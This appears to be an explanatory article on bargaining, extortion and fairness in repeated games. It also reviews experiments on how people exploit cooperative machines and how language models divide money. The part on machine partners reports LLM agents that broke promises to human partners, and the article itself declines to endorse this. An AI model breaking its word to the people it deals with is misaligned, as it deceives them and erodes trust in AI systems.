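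Generous tit-for-tat players break the cycle by sometimes cooperating after a defection, but a partner can exploit them if they forgive more than a third of defections. A partner who defects once on purpose gains 2, then loses 3 in the next round if the player retaliates. If the player forgives with probability g, the partner's expected loss is 3 × (1 − g), so defecting once leaves the partner better off when g is more than 1/3.

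A win-stay, lose-shift player repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0. After a mistake, two such players both defect once and then go back to cooperating.

The table shows average earnings per round in a long game in which every player makes the wrong move 1% of the time.

| Strategy | With a partner who plays the same way | Against a constant defector | What the defector earns |
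|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2.99 | 0.04 | 4.94 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving one defection in four | 2.96 | 0.78 | 2.04 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.54 | 2.99 |

Unconditional cooperators do very well together, but a defector who meets one has no reason to stop defecting. Forgiving a quarter of defections lowers a player's payoff by about 0.24 a round against a constant defector and raises it by 0.71 with a partner who plays the same way. The defector earns only 2.04 a round against this forgiving player, less than it would earn by cooperating. Against a win-stay, lose-shift player, defecting earns slightly more than cooperating, because that player returns to cooperation every other round.

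### Extortion in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

A player who responds to defection can still end up with a bad deal. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. For example, an extortioner can make sure that

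own average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1)

Mutual defection would give each player 1 point, and the extortioner gains three times as much above that as the partner does. Press and Dyson call the 3 the extortion factor.

To do this, the extortioner only has to remember the last round and cooperate with the right probability after each outcome. The extortioner calculates a score for that round by subtracting 1 from each player's payoff, then subtracting three times the partner's result from their own. The probability of cooperating next is this score divided by 26, plus 1 if the extortioner cooperated in the last round.

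| Last round | Score | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0% |

Press and Dyson prove the result with matrix algebra, but a shorter argument also shows it. Each score, divided by 26, is the average change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. In a long game those changes must average zero, because cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever. The scores must then average zero too, which is the relation the extortioner wanted.

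The partner can only raise or lower both players' scores together. A partner who always cooperates earns 1.91, while the extortioner earns 3.73. A partner who cooperates at random half the time earns 1.52, and the extortioner earns 2.56. If the partner never cooperates, both earn 1. A longer memory doesn't help the partner. Partners who adjust their play to raise their own score will drift towards full cooperation, and in Press and Dyson's simulations they always reached it.

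Tit-for-tat has an extortion factor of 1, so both players earn the same. Higher factors give the extortioner more, though never more than 4.33 on average, and shrink the partner's gain from cooperating towards zero. At a factor of 5, a partner who always cooperates gets 1.59 and the extortioner gets 3.94.

Press and Dyson point out that extortion turns the game into an ultimatum game if the partner understands what is happening. The partner can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope that the extortioner will ask for less. If the extortioner has fixed a strategy and stopped monitoring the game, refusing won't lower the demand.

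### Partners who make extortion costly

Press and Dyson assumed that the extortioner keeps a fixed strategy and the partner adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed this assumption and looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less by demanding more. They call these strategies unbending.

Some of them are surprisingly generous. One unbending player always cooperates after both players cooperated. This player also cooperates 30% of the time after being let down, 80% of the time after letting the partner down, and 20% of the time after both defected. These probabilities force a relation of their own:

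3 − own average = 2 × (3 − partner's average)

If the players fall short of full cooperation, the unbending player bears twice as much of the shortfall as the partner. An extortioner also imposes a relation between the two scores, and only one pair of scores satisfies both relations.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's score if the partner always cooperates | Extortioner's score against the unbending player | Unbending player's score |
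|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

The extortioner still beats the unbending player at every factor above 1, but would earn more by being fair. An extortioner who wants a high score will therefore reduce the factor to 1, while one who only wants to finish ahead has no reason to.

While a player resists an extortion factor of 3, they get 1.40 points a round, but they could get 1.91 by giving in. Losing that half point is worthwhile only if the extortioner is likely to change course, so each side does better if the other adapts.

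In experiments, people sometimes resist extortion and sometimes give in to it. Chen and Fu describe experiments in which people refused to cooperate fully with extortioners, which greatly reduced the extortioners' payoffs. Some players stopped resisting when they knew the extortioner was a programmed computer, or when the extortioner got a bonus for winning. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played a long game against opponents they knew were computers, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

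Whether a fair agent can be exploited also depends on the payoffs. Suppose two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while the cooperator loses 3. The pair then does worse in total when only one cooperates than when both defect. Chen and Fu show that in games like this, a win-stay, lose-shift player outscores any extortioner, and a greedier extortioner loses more.

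### Bargaining with someone who honestly disagrees

Someone who demands a larger share may sincerely think it is fair and not be attempting extortion. In that case, an agent that never accepts less than what it considers its fair share would lose a deal that both sides wanted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of artificial agents, suggested a way to deal with this in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). He imagined two agents that can read each other's code and so can make binding agreements. They play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma that Ana and Ben played earlier, except that mutual defection gives each agent 2 instead of 1. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect.

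Suppose the second agent will only agree to a deal in which it defects once and the first agent never does. The payoffs are (9, 14), the same lopsided deal that Ana had with Ben. The first agent would gain a point by accepting, since it gets only 8 if they can't agree. Yudkowsky thinks it should refuse, because otherwise every agent that can predict its behaviour will offer it this deal and never (12, 12).

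But suppose the second agent honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair, and would be as indignant about (12, 12) as the first agent is about (9, 14). If the first agent gives in to (11, 13), it rewards others for adopting ideas of fairness that favour themselves. But it can safely accept (10, 11), because the second agent then gets 11, less than the 12 it would have had from an even split, and so gains nothing from its demand. Both agents still get more than 8.

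The general principle is that an agent should accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would in the deal the agent considers fair. This prevents exploitation because the other side can't do better than in that fair deal by pushing the agent below its fair share.

Yudkowsky suggests that each agent prepare a list of concessions, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), in which every step is worse for both sides. Suppose two agents are dividing 200 points, and the first thinks (100, 100) is fair while the second thinks (96, 104) is. If each gives up 2 points for every point it takes from the other, their lists meet at (92, 96). If the second agent had exaggerated and claimed that (80, 120) was fair, the lists would have met at (60, 80), leaving it with 16 fewer points.

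### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) turned this idea into a general procedure. Each player has a "fair set" of all the outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited. The players choose an outcome in everyone's fair set that can't be improved for anybody without making someone else worse off or leaving someone's fair set.

Without further conditions, the shared set could be empty, so Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, restricts what counts as a fair set. Roughly, a player must always have some response to the others that leaves it feeling unexploited, and a small change in what the others do must not require a sudden jump in that response. He proves that, under this condition, there is always at least one outcome all the players can accept.

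In one of his examples, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so full cooperation leaves each with 1. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that for every point it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall 0.1 short of 0.8. The best outcome both accept as fair is for each to cooperate about 77% of the time and earn 0.77. They lose almost a quarter of what full cooperation would give them, but they still cooperate most of the time despite disagreeing about what is fair.

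In another example, one player is an unconditional cooperator, which considers any outcome fair as long as it has cooperated. The other player objects only to getting less than its partner. The procedure then doesn't determine how much the second player has to give back, so the unconditional cooperator may get full cooperation in return or none at all.

Garrabrant's fair sets aren't necessarily fair in the ordinary sense, because a player may think it fair to exploit others. The procedure only protects players from outcomes they themselves reject.

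### Wasted value, different scales and the choice of a fair point

This protection leaves agents who honestly disagree worse off. In the example with 200 points, the two agents end up with 188 between them, although both would prefer any even or nearly even split of the full 200.

Another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, replied that most of this waste is unnecessary. He proposed giving each agent what the other agent thinks it deserves. The first agent would get 96, because that is the second agent's view of its fair share, and the second would get 100. Neither can raise its own score by changing its view of fairness, because that view only affects what the other gets.

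The weakness of Armstrong's proposal is that the second agent gets 100 whether it says the first deserves 96 or 10, so a slightly spiteful agent could badly hurt the first without losing anything itself. An agent could also threaten to do this while they negotiate. Even a small penalty for each step away from the other's fair point gives the second agent a reason to be honest. Several people in the discussion concluded that agents who trust each other should use tiny penalties, and agents who don't should use larger ones.

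Some waste is probably unavoidable. Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining rule can both avoid waste in every case and remove agents' reasons to lie about what they want. The article *Ultimatum Game* describes Yudkowsky's proposal as an attempt to waste as little as possible while keeping agents honest.

A more basic objection is that utilities have no common scale. Doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices, so (12, 12) and (24, 12) can describe the same outcome, and we can't tell from the numbers whether that outcome is equal. Yudkowsky accepts this and assumes that each agent already has some way of finding a fair point. His principle covers only how to defend that point.

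One commenter suggested choosing the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement, a rule the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. In the four-round game, (12, 12) gives 4 × 4 = 16 and (9, 14) gives 1 × 6 = 6, so the rule picks (12, 12) over (9, 14). Doubling one side's utilities doubles every product, so the rule still picks the same outcome. Bargaining theorists have other rules with this property, though the commenter thought this was the only reasonable one. Two agents who use different rules can still disagree about which outcome is fair.

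An agent also has to know the other side's alternatives. Selling a stingy buyer half as many paperclips on worse terms doesn't punish them if they can get the other half next door at the same price. Yudkowsky's principle works only if the agent counts everything the other side ends up with.

### Refusing some low offers at random

A responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or refuse, so it can't answer an offer with a slightly worse deal for both. It can get the same effect by refusing some of the time. Suppose the sum is 10 and the responder thinks 5 is fair. It gets nothing from a proposer who thinks 4.99 is fair if it refuses everything below 5, but if it accepts everything, anyone who can predict this will make very low offers.

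Yudkowsky's solution is to accept an offer x below 5 with a probability just under

5/(10 − x)

The proposer keeps 10 − x if the responder accepts, so they can expect just under 5 from any low offer and exactly 5 from a fair one. The table compares this with how often people accepted each offer in one set of experiments that *Ultimatum Game* reports.

| Offer | Acceptance under the rule | Responder's average | Proposer's average | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average with people |
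|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 96% | 4.8 |
| 4 | 83% | 3.3 | just under 5 | 79% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.1 | just under 5 | 45% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 62% | 1.2 | just under 5 | 27% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.6 | just under 5 | 20% | 1.8 |

People accept offers of 4 about as often as the rule prescribes, but they accept lower offers much less often. They may have good reason to do this if some other responders are soft, meaning they accept low offers too often. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 about 70% of the time, which gives the proposer 4.9 on average, but soft responders accept it 90% of the time, which gives 6.3. If more than one responder in 14 is soft, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering 3 to everyone than by splitting evenly and getting 5. Soft responders therefore leave the others worse off, because the others have to refuse more often to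 keep offers fair.

Proposers can protect themselves in the same way. A proposer who thinks 5 is fair and meets a responder that refuses anything under 9 can offer 9 at most 55% of the time. The responder then averages less than 5, so it gains nothing by holding out for 9.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* stresses that a low offer may be an honest mistake, and that the responder should avoid destroying everything the proposer hoped to gain. The rule isn't meant as revenge, and refusing more often than necessary adds to the waste. For example, if a responder accepted an offer of 4 only 40% of the time and an offer of 1 only 10% of the time, proposers would still do best by offering 5, but the responder would lose many more deals.

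The rule fails if the proposer can come back with another offer. A proposer who offers 1 keeps 9 about 56% of the time. If the responder rejects that, the proposer offers 5, which the responder accepts. The proposer averages 7.2 and the responder 2.8. Readers raised this problem in response to *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024), which defends the rule. Samin answered that the responder should reject early offers outright, explain its policy, and randomize only when it believes an offer is final. This makes sense against someone who is testing the responder, but a partner may also improve an offer because they have learned something new, and the responder often can't tell the difference.

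Critics also asked why the responder, rather than the proposer, should get to commit to a policy. If the proposer has already committed to offering 1 whatever happens, refusing gains the responder nothing in that deal. Samin answers that nobody would commit to this if they expected responders to refuse. But a proposer might commit first because it expects responders to be sensible and take the 1. Each side has the same reason to commit and hope the other gives way, so the rule can't by itself decide who should give way.

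### Honest difference and false claims

An agent that follows this rule, with a fair point of 5, can reject offers from people who grew up with other norms and didn't mean to exploit it. The average Machiguenga offer was 26%, or 2.6 out of 10. The agent accepts that offer with a probability just under 5/7.4, or 68%, so about a third of deals fail. The proposer averages 5 instead of 7.4, and the agent averages 1.8. A Machiguenga responder would nearly always have accepted the 2.6.

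The table applies the rule to the average offers in several of the fifteen societies. It assumes that everyone offers their society's average, so it is only a rough guide.

| Society | Average offer out of 10 | Deals that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Quichua | 2.5 | 33% |
| Machiguenga | 2.6 | 32% |
| Hadza | 3.3 | 25% |
| Tsimane | 3.7 | 21% |
| Orma | 4.3 | 12% |
| Aché | 4.8 | 4% |
| Lamalera | 5.7 | 0% |

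A high failure rate might be tolerable if it led people to make higher offers. But someone who bargains with the agent only once, and has never heard of its policy, can't respond to it. The refusals then waste money without raising offers, and they may look like an insult or a sign that the agent is broken.

An agent could instead accept whatever its partner considers fair. It would then never lose a deal with an honest Machiguenga proposer, but a proposer who thinks 5 is fair could claim to follow a norm of 2.6 and keep 7.4. Accepting the midpoint between 5 and the norm the partner claims doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest partner will claim a norm of zero and offer 2.5.

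People have the same incentive to misstate what they expect to happen. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If the drivers are asked what would normally happen, each has a reason to say the other would swerve, whether or not they believe it.

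An agent that can't tell an honest difference in norms from a strategic claim can refuse some offers at random, which takes money from honest partners, or accept them, which rewards dishonest ones. It does better if it can check some claims, for instance by finding out what people in that place usually offer each other. A partner who falsely claims that the norm is to offer 2.6 out of 10 keeps 7.4 if the agent believes them. If the agent refuses whenever it catches a lie, lying earns no more than an even split once the agent catches about 32% of false claims, since 68% of 7.4 is about 5. Without checks, the agent would have to refuse the same share of these offers at random, and honest partners would lose deals too. Checking works only if it rarely mistakes an honest partner for a liar and the evidence comes from a source the partner can't easily influence.

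The agent could also change its fair point after many refusals, as a newcomer learns local prices. But partners who know this can all make low offers until it learns to accept them. One commenter on Samin's proposal thought that in complicated bargains, an agent that never updates its fair point could waste almost as much as one that always refuses. Nobody in the discussion offered a way for the agent to learn from others' expectations without letting partners exploit it.

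### Removing the reward for threats

Some researchers have since tried to define a fair point that threats can't move. The ROSE value, which a researcher proposed online in 2022, is a rule for dividing gains between players who can pay each other. It averages the results that would follow if each player in turn had the initiative.

Suppose a factory owner can gain $10 by dumping waste in a stream, which would cost a farmer $100. Under an older rule, the CoCo value, the farmer pays the owner not to dump, and the payment is half the sum of the owner's gain and the farmer's loss, or $55. Under the ROSE value, the farmer pays only the $10 that the owner gives up. If dumping gained the owner nothing, the CoCo value would still give the owner $50, while the ROSE value would give nothing, so the owner would have no reason to look for new ways to hurt the farmer.

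The same rule can underpay people who are useful. A reader pointed out that a baker who has already baked a loaf, and could only throw it away, would get almost nothing for it. To avoid this, the baker would have to agree on a price before baking. The ROSE value can also give more than one answer, and the players then have to bargain over which to use. And it doesn't stop every threat, because a threat to do harm unless paid is hard to distinguish from an offer to help if paid.

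### Making disagreement less costly

Another approach reduces the damage caused by disagreement about fairness without resolving the disagreement. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example based on the game of Chicken. Two players can dare or swerve, and one of them can also concede, which gives that player 0 and the other player 8. That player would not normally concede, because swerving always gives them more.

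The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of acting, and commit to carrying out a milder version of the outcome those choices would have produced.

| What they choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

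For instance, if the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes, which gives payoffs of 8 and 0, and the first then pays back 3. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players face the same choices as before and should play the same way. Neither player does worse in any of the four cases, and they never have to agree on who should swerve.

This protects the players from disaster but doesn't make the result fairer, because the player who dares while the other swerves still gets more. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, presents this as an advantage, because agents can accept the change without losing bargaining power. DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, also warns that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, might make commitments that rule out these agreements before anyone considers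 them. An agent that expects disagreement to do less harm might also demand more.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. Under suitable conditions, neither side does worse than if it had given in completely.

In the earlier example, this means a proposer who thinks it fair to keep 7.4 and a responder who thinks 5 each is fair would settle on 5 for the proposer and 2.6 for the responder. The remaining 2.4 would go to waste or to a third party. This is also Armstrong's solution, in which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. The proposer does no better than with an even split, so a false claim still gains nothing. But the responder gets 2.6 for certain, instead of an average of 1.8 from refusing at random. To reach this result, the programs have to read each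 other's code exactly and both sides have to take part, and a person making an offer to a stranger can't meet either condition.

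## How people treat cooperative machines, and how fairly language models play

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other. This may be because they expect a machine to act selfishly, or because they expect it to cooperate and see nothing wrong with taking advantage of it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (*Algorithm exploitation*, 2021) tested both explanations in nine experiments, and the results mostly support the second.

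### Expecting cooperation and not returning it

In one study's version of the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points for each player or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player could either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an artificial agent, and the agent cooperated about as often as people in the same role had.

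The table shows how many Americans cooperated in four games that they played once, and how many expected their partner to cooperate.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with a machine | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected a machine to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
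| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

The trust game is the clearest case, because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated. The first player gets 30 points by ending the game immediately. Trusting earns 70 points if the second player reciprocates and nothing otherwise, so it does better on average only if at least 43% of second players reciprocate. With these Americans, a person who trusted would get about 53 points on average, while a machine would get about 24, less than by ending the game.

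People might also defect because they want to beat the machine, even if they end up with less themselves. The Stag Hunt tests this. Two cooperators get 100 points each, while a player who defects always gets 50 and leaves a cooperating partner with nothing. Defecting against a cooperator therefore puts a player ahead of their partner but earns them 50 points less than cooperating would. Few people did this, even against machines, which suggests that people exploit machines for the money.

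In later experiments, Karpus and colleagues described the agent differently and added a game in which participants knew that their partner had been kind to them. Participants still returned less kindness to machines than to humans. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not machines.

These participants may not have done anything unfair. Nobody received the machine's points, so a player who took 100 instead of 70 deprived no one. Other researchers have found that people share more with a computer when its earnings go to a person. The participants may therefore have treated the machine worse than people would treat a delivery robot whose owner loses money when it has to wait.

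The results also fit the idea that people are fair to each other because they care about what others receive. More than half of second players' cooperation in the trust game disappeared when they played a machine and nobody stood to benefit. If they had reciprocated only out of habit, they should have treated the machine much like a person. Concern for others makes it harder to explain the third of players who still cooperated with a machine.

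### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared how 600 people in Japan played the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma with how 604 Americans had played them for the earlier study. In Japan, 397 people played the trust game and 203 played the prisoner's dilemma. They played online in the summer of 2021, with translated instructions and similar pay.

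| Role | US, with a person | US, with a machine | Japan, with a person | Japan, with a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Americans and Japanese people cooperated with other people at similar rates, and the small differences could be due to chance. But when the partner in the trust game was a machine, cooperation by second players fell by 41 percentage points in the United States and by only 10 in Japan. A machine that trusted Japanese players could be expected to score about 39 points, more than if it ended the game.

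Among second players, 70% in Japan expected the machine to cooperate, compared with 83% in the United States, so greater faith in machines doesn't explain why Japanese players cooperated more.

Among Japanese players who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with people and 61% with machines. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and Karpus and colleagues conclude that the exploitation of machines is absent in Japan. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, so there may well be some exploitation of machines there.

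There is better evidence that the gap between how players treat people and machines is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although it comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gap among players who expected cooperation was also smaller in Japan, but the difference between the countries could easily be due to chance.

After each game, participants rated six emotions from 0 to 6. The next table shows the average ratings given by participants who had exploited a cooperative machine.

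| Emotion | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Anger | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Disappointment | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Happiness | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Victoriousness | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Relief | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Americans felt more guilt about exploiting a person (1.5) than a machine (0.7), while Japanese participants felt about the same guilt in both cases. Guilt might explain why fewer Japanese players exploited machines. But people reported these feelings after choosing, and those who would have felt worst about exploiting a machine had probably cooperated, so they aren't in the table. Even the Japanese players who exploited a machine reported much more happiness than guilt.

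The researchers mention evidence that people in Japan are more likely than Americans to think robots can feel emotions. They also suggest that Japanese players may worry more about their reputation, or may think of a person behind the machine. The experiment didn't test any of these explanations. A review of 50 studies found that people in Japan and Korea viewed robots less positively than people in several Western countries did, which casts doubt on the popular explanation that Buddhism and animism make Japanese people fond of robots.

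A comparison of only Japan and the United States cannot separate culture from other differences between the two countries, such as language and economic conditions. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that by "culture" they mean only the country where someone lives. They also cite a study in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than vehicles with human drivers, so the result from Japan may not extend to the rest of East Asia. LMU Munich's press release, *Philosophy* (2025), went beyond the data by contrasting Japan with "the West". An earlier study in Britain also found that people exploit machines, but this comparison included no European participants.

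### Familiar faces and broken promises

An earlier experiment found no difference between the two countries. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had 468 Americans and 477 Japanese people play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner who had a virtual face. Some participants thought they were playing with a person and others with a machine. In fact, they all played with a program that defected in the first round and then used tit-for-tat.

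When the face looked typical of the other country, participants cooperated in 41% of rounds with a supposed person and 34% with a machine. There was no clear gap when the face looked typical of their own country. The pattern held in both countries, so Japanese participants also cooperated less with a foreign-looking machine than with a foreign-looking person.

This doesn't directly contradict the later study. In a repeated game with a partner who retaliates, people have a selfish reason to cooperate, so a low cooperation rate needn't mean that they are exploiting anyone. The evidence for the result on faces is also weak. De Melo and Terada analysed the two kinds of face separately, and a gap in one analysis but not the other doesn't prove that the gaps differ. They also suggest that part of the gap may have arisen because participants were especially cooperative with foreign-looking people.

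The partner's expressions had a larger effect. Some partners smiled after mutual cooperation and showed regret after exploiting the participant, while others did the reverse. Participants cooperated in about 45% of rounds with the first kind and 29% with the second, although both kinds chose their moves the same way. When machines showed the cooperative expressions, participants treated even foreign-looking ones about as well as people.

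Ophelia Deroy, who worked on both Karpus studies, argues in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that people will exploit a robot once they realise it will cooperate whatever they do. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) compared such an agent with two others in an experiment with 1,152 participants. All three ran on a large language model, a program trained on text and able to hold a conversation. The researchers instructed one to help its partner, one to pursue only its own interest, and one to balance its own interest with the common good while slightly favouring itself.

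Participants exchanged messages with a new partner before each round of a prisoner's dilemma, and they knew whether their partners were people or machines. They cooperated with a fair agent about as much as other participants did with people. They cooperated significantly less with a selfish agent and with a helpful agent that always cooperated.

| Partner | How often the partner broke a promise to cooperate | How often participants broke theirs |
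|---|---|---|
| Helpful agent | 0% | 68% |
| Fair agent | 10% | 57% |
| Selfish agent | 72% | 79% |

People still took advantage of the fair agent, breaking more than half of their promises to it, compared with 45% of their promises to other people. They cooperated with it as much as with people partly because they more often agreed to cooperate with it.

Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when agents broke a few promises, but this doesn't mean that a machine should occasionally lie. The fair agent differed from the helpful one in its aims and messages as well as in how often it broke promises, and any of these differences could have made people more cooperative. To isolate the effect of broken promises, an experiment would have to vary only how often the same agent breaks its word. An agent can also respond to defection or refuse bad deals without breaking any promises.

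The best predictor of cooperation was what participants thought others would do. Those who met the fair agent estimated on average that 54% of other participants cooperated, while those who met the helpful agent estimated 39%. People who met the helpful agent were split between expecting others to return its cooperation and expecting them to exploit it. This fits the norm view, because people seemed to agree on how to treat a fair partner but not on how to treat one who never objects.

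### What people think a model should do on someone's behalf

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States what is appropriate when a language model bargains for a person. Participants gave ratings from −1 to 1, using Krupka and Weber's method.

In the first experiment, 1,153 British adults rated every way of dividing £10 in a dictator game. For half of them, the dictator was a person, and for the others it was a model deciding on a person's behalf. Both groups thought an equal split the most appropriate. But the group judging the model rated every split that favoured the dictator as less appropriate than the other group did. Giving away £4, for instance, scored 0.21 lower for a model than for a person.

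An equal split scored 0.20 lower too, so a stricter standard of fairness for models can't be the only reason for the lower ratings. Some raters may have disliked leaving such a decision to a model at all, but that can't fully explain the ratings either, because they hardly differed when the dictator gave away £8 or more.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. They thought it more appropriate to refuse an offer of more than half when it came from a model than when it came from a person. This was not the case for low offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that a model's offer of more than half seems unfair to the person the model is working for. People may see a model that gives away its user's money as incompetent rather than kind.

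People also thought it about as appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to refuse it. So a model that turns down bad deals for its user doesn't seem to break any norm, at least among Americans.

People don't always act on these judgments. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment in which people demanded higher offers from a language model. In another, people refused low offers more often from an AI than from a person, and refused high offers less often. The result for high offers is the opposite of what the ratings suggest. The second experiment used a repeated game, which may explain part of the difference.

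### How language models divide money

Language models have no use for the money in these games, so a generous answer is no sacrifice. Their answers are still worth studying because a model that bargains on someone's behalf might divide real money the same way.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models in the dictator game: DeepSeek V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Most were small or already old when the study appeared that November. Each model answered each of ten neutral versions of the question ten times.

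Most of the models usually gave half, while people give about 28% on average. When the models didn't split equally, they mostly gave more than half, although Qwen kept the larger share more often than the others did.

The researchers also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models, but longer ones taken from commercial chatbots sometimes had a large effect. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts each made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini noticeably more generous, while Claude's had little effect on any model. A company could therefore change how its model divides money when it rewrites the system prompt for some other purpose.

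Small changes in wording also affected the results. Gemini gave away far more when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". It also became more generous as the sum grew, while people tend to become less generous.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (August 2026) had twelve language models bargain with copies of themselves. Anyone can download these models, and the largest is Qwen3-32B, so the study doesn't show how the leading commercial models play. In the ultimatum game, seven models offered close to half, three offered about a fifth, and Qwen2.5-7B offered 60%. Only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average of 40%.

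A model that bargains with a copy of itself receives only the kind of offer it makes. To compare the models on the same offers, Bin Tareaf also gave responders a fixed set of offers ranging from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, while Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 refused nearly all of them.

In a second version, a responder who refused got 40 points, so one who wanted the most points should refuse anything below 40. Offers between 30 and 40 test whether a model does this or only copies how people play, because a model that copies people would accept them. Seven of nine models never got such an offer from their own copies. With the fixed offers, only a small version of DeepSeek's R1, the one model trained to reason step by step, consistently refused everything below 40. Qwen3-8B still accepted everything, even 10 points instead of 40. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 but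 accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf thinks it was repeating the well-known finding that people refuse less than about a third, instead of working out which choice gave more points.

A model that repeats patterns from its training data about people can look fair in a standard game and then make obvious mistakes when the payoffs change. Results from the other games also suggest that models resemble people only superficially. In the public goods game, eight of eleven models first contributed about half of their points, much as people do. People's contributions have usually fallen to about 15% by the tenth round, but none of the models matched that level, and seven were contributing more than at the start.

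The option to punish raised contributions in Boston and Copenhagen but lowered them in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. In the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less when the two choices appeared in the opposite order. These models' cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a partner who tried to exploit them.

### Local behaviour or a stereotype of it

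Even a model that always offered 40% would match an average drawn mostly from students, but it would offer the Machiguenga much more than they usually offer each other, and the people of Lamalera much less. To match local norms everywhere, a model would have to adjust its play in the right direction for each place.

Some models play differently in different languages. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports a public goods game with prompts in several languages. GPT-4o's behaviour depended heavily on the language, while Mistral's hardly changed. Claude tended to contribute even when the prompt encouraged selfishness. But if a model's behaviour changes with the language, that doesn't show that it plays as speakers of that language do. In another test, two models changed in opposite directions.

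That test, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), looked at the advice that Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave on personal dilemmas in ten countries. It compared 840 answers with the World Values Survey, a large international survey of people's attitudes. On the whole, the advice was more individualistic than the survey answers, most of all for Nigeria. In local languages, Claude's advice was less individualistic, Gemini's was more so, and GPT-5.4's was much the same.

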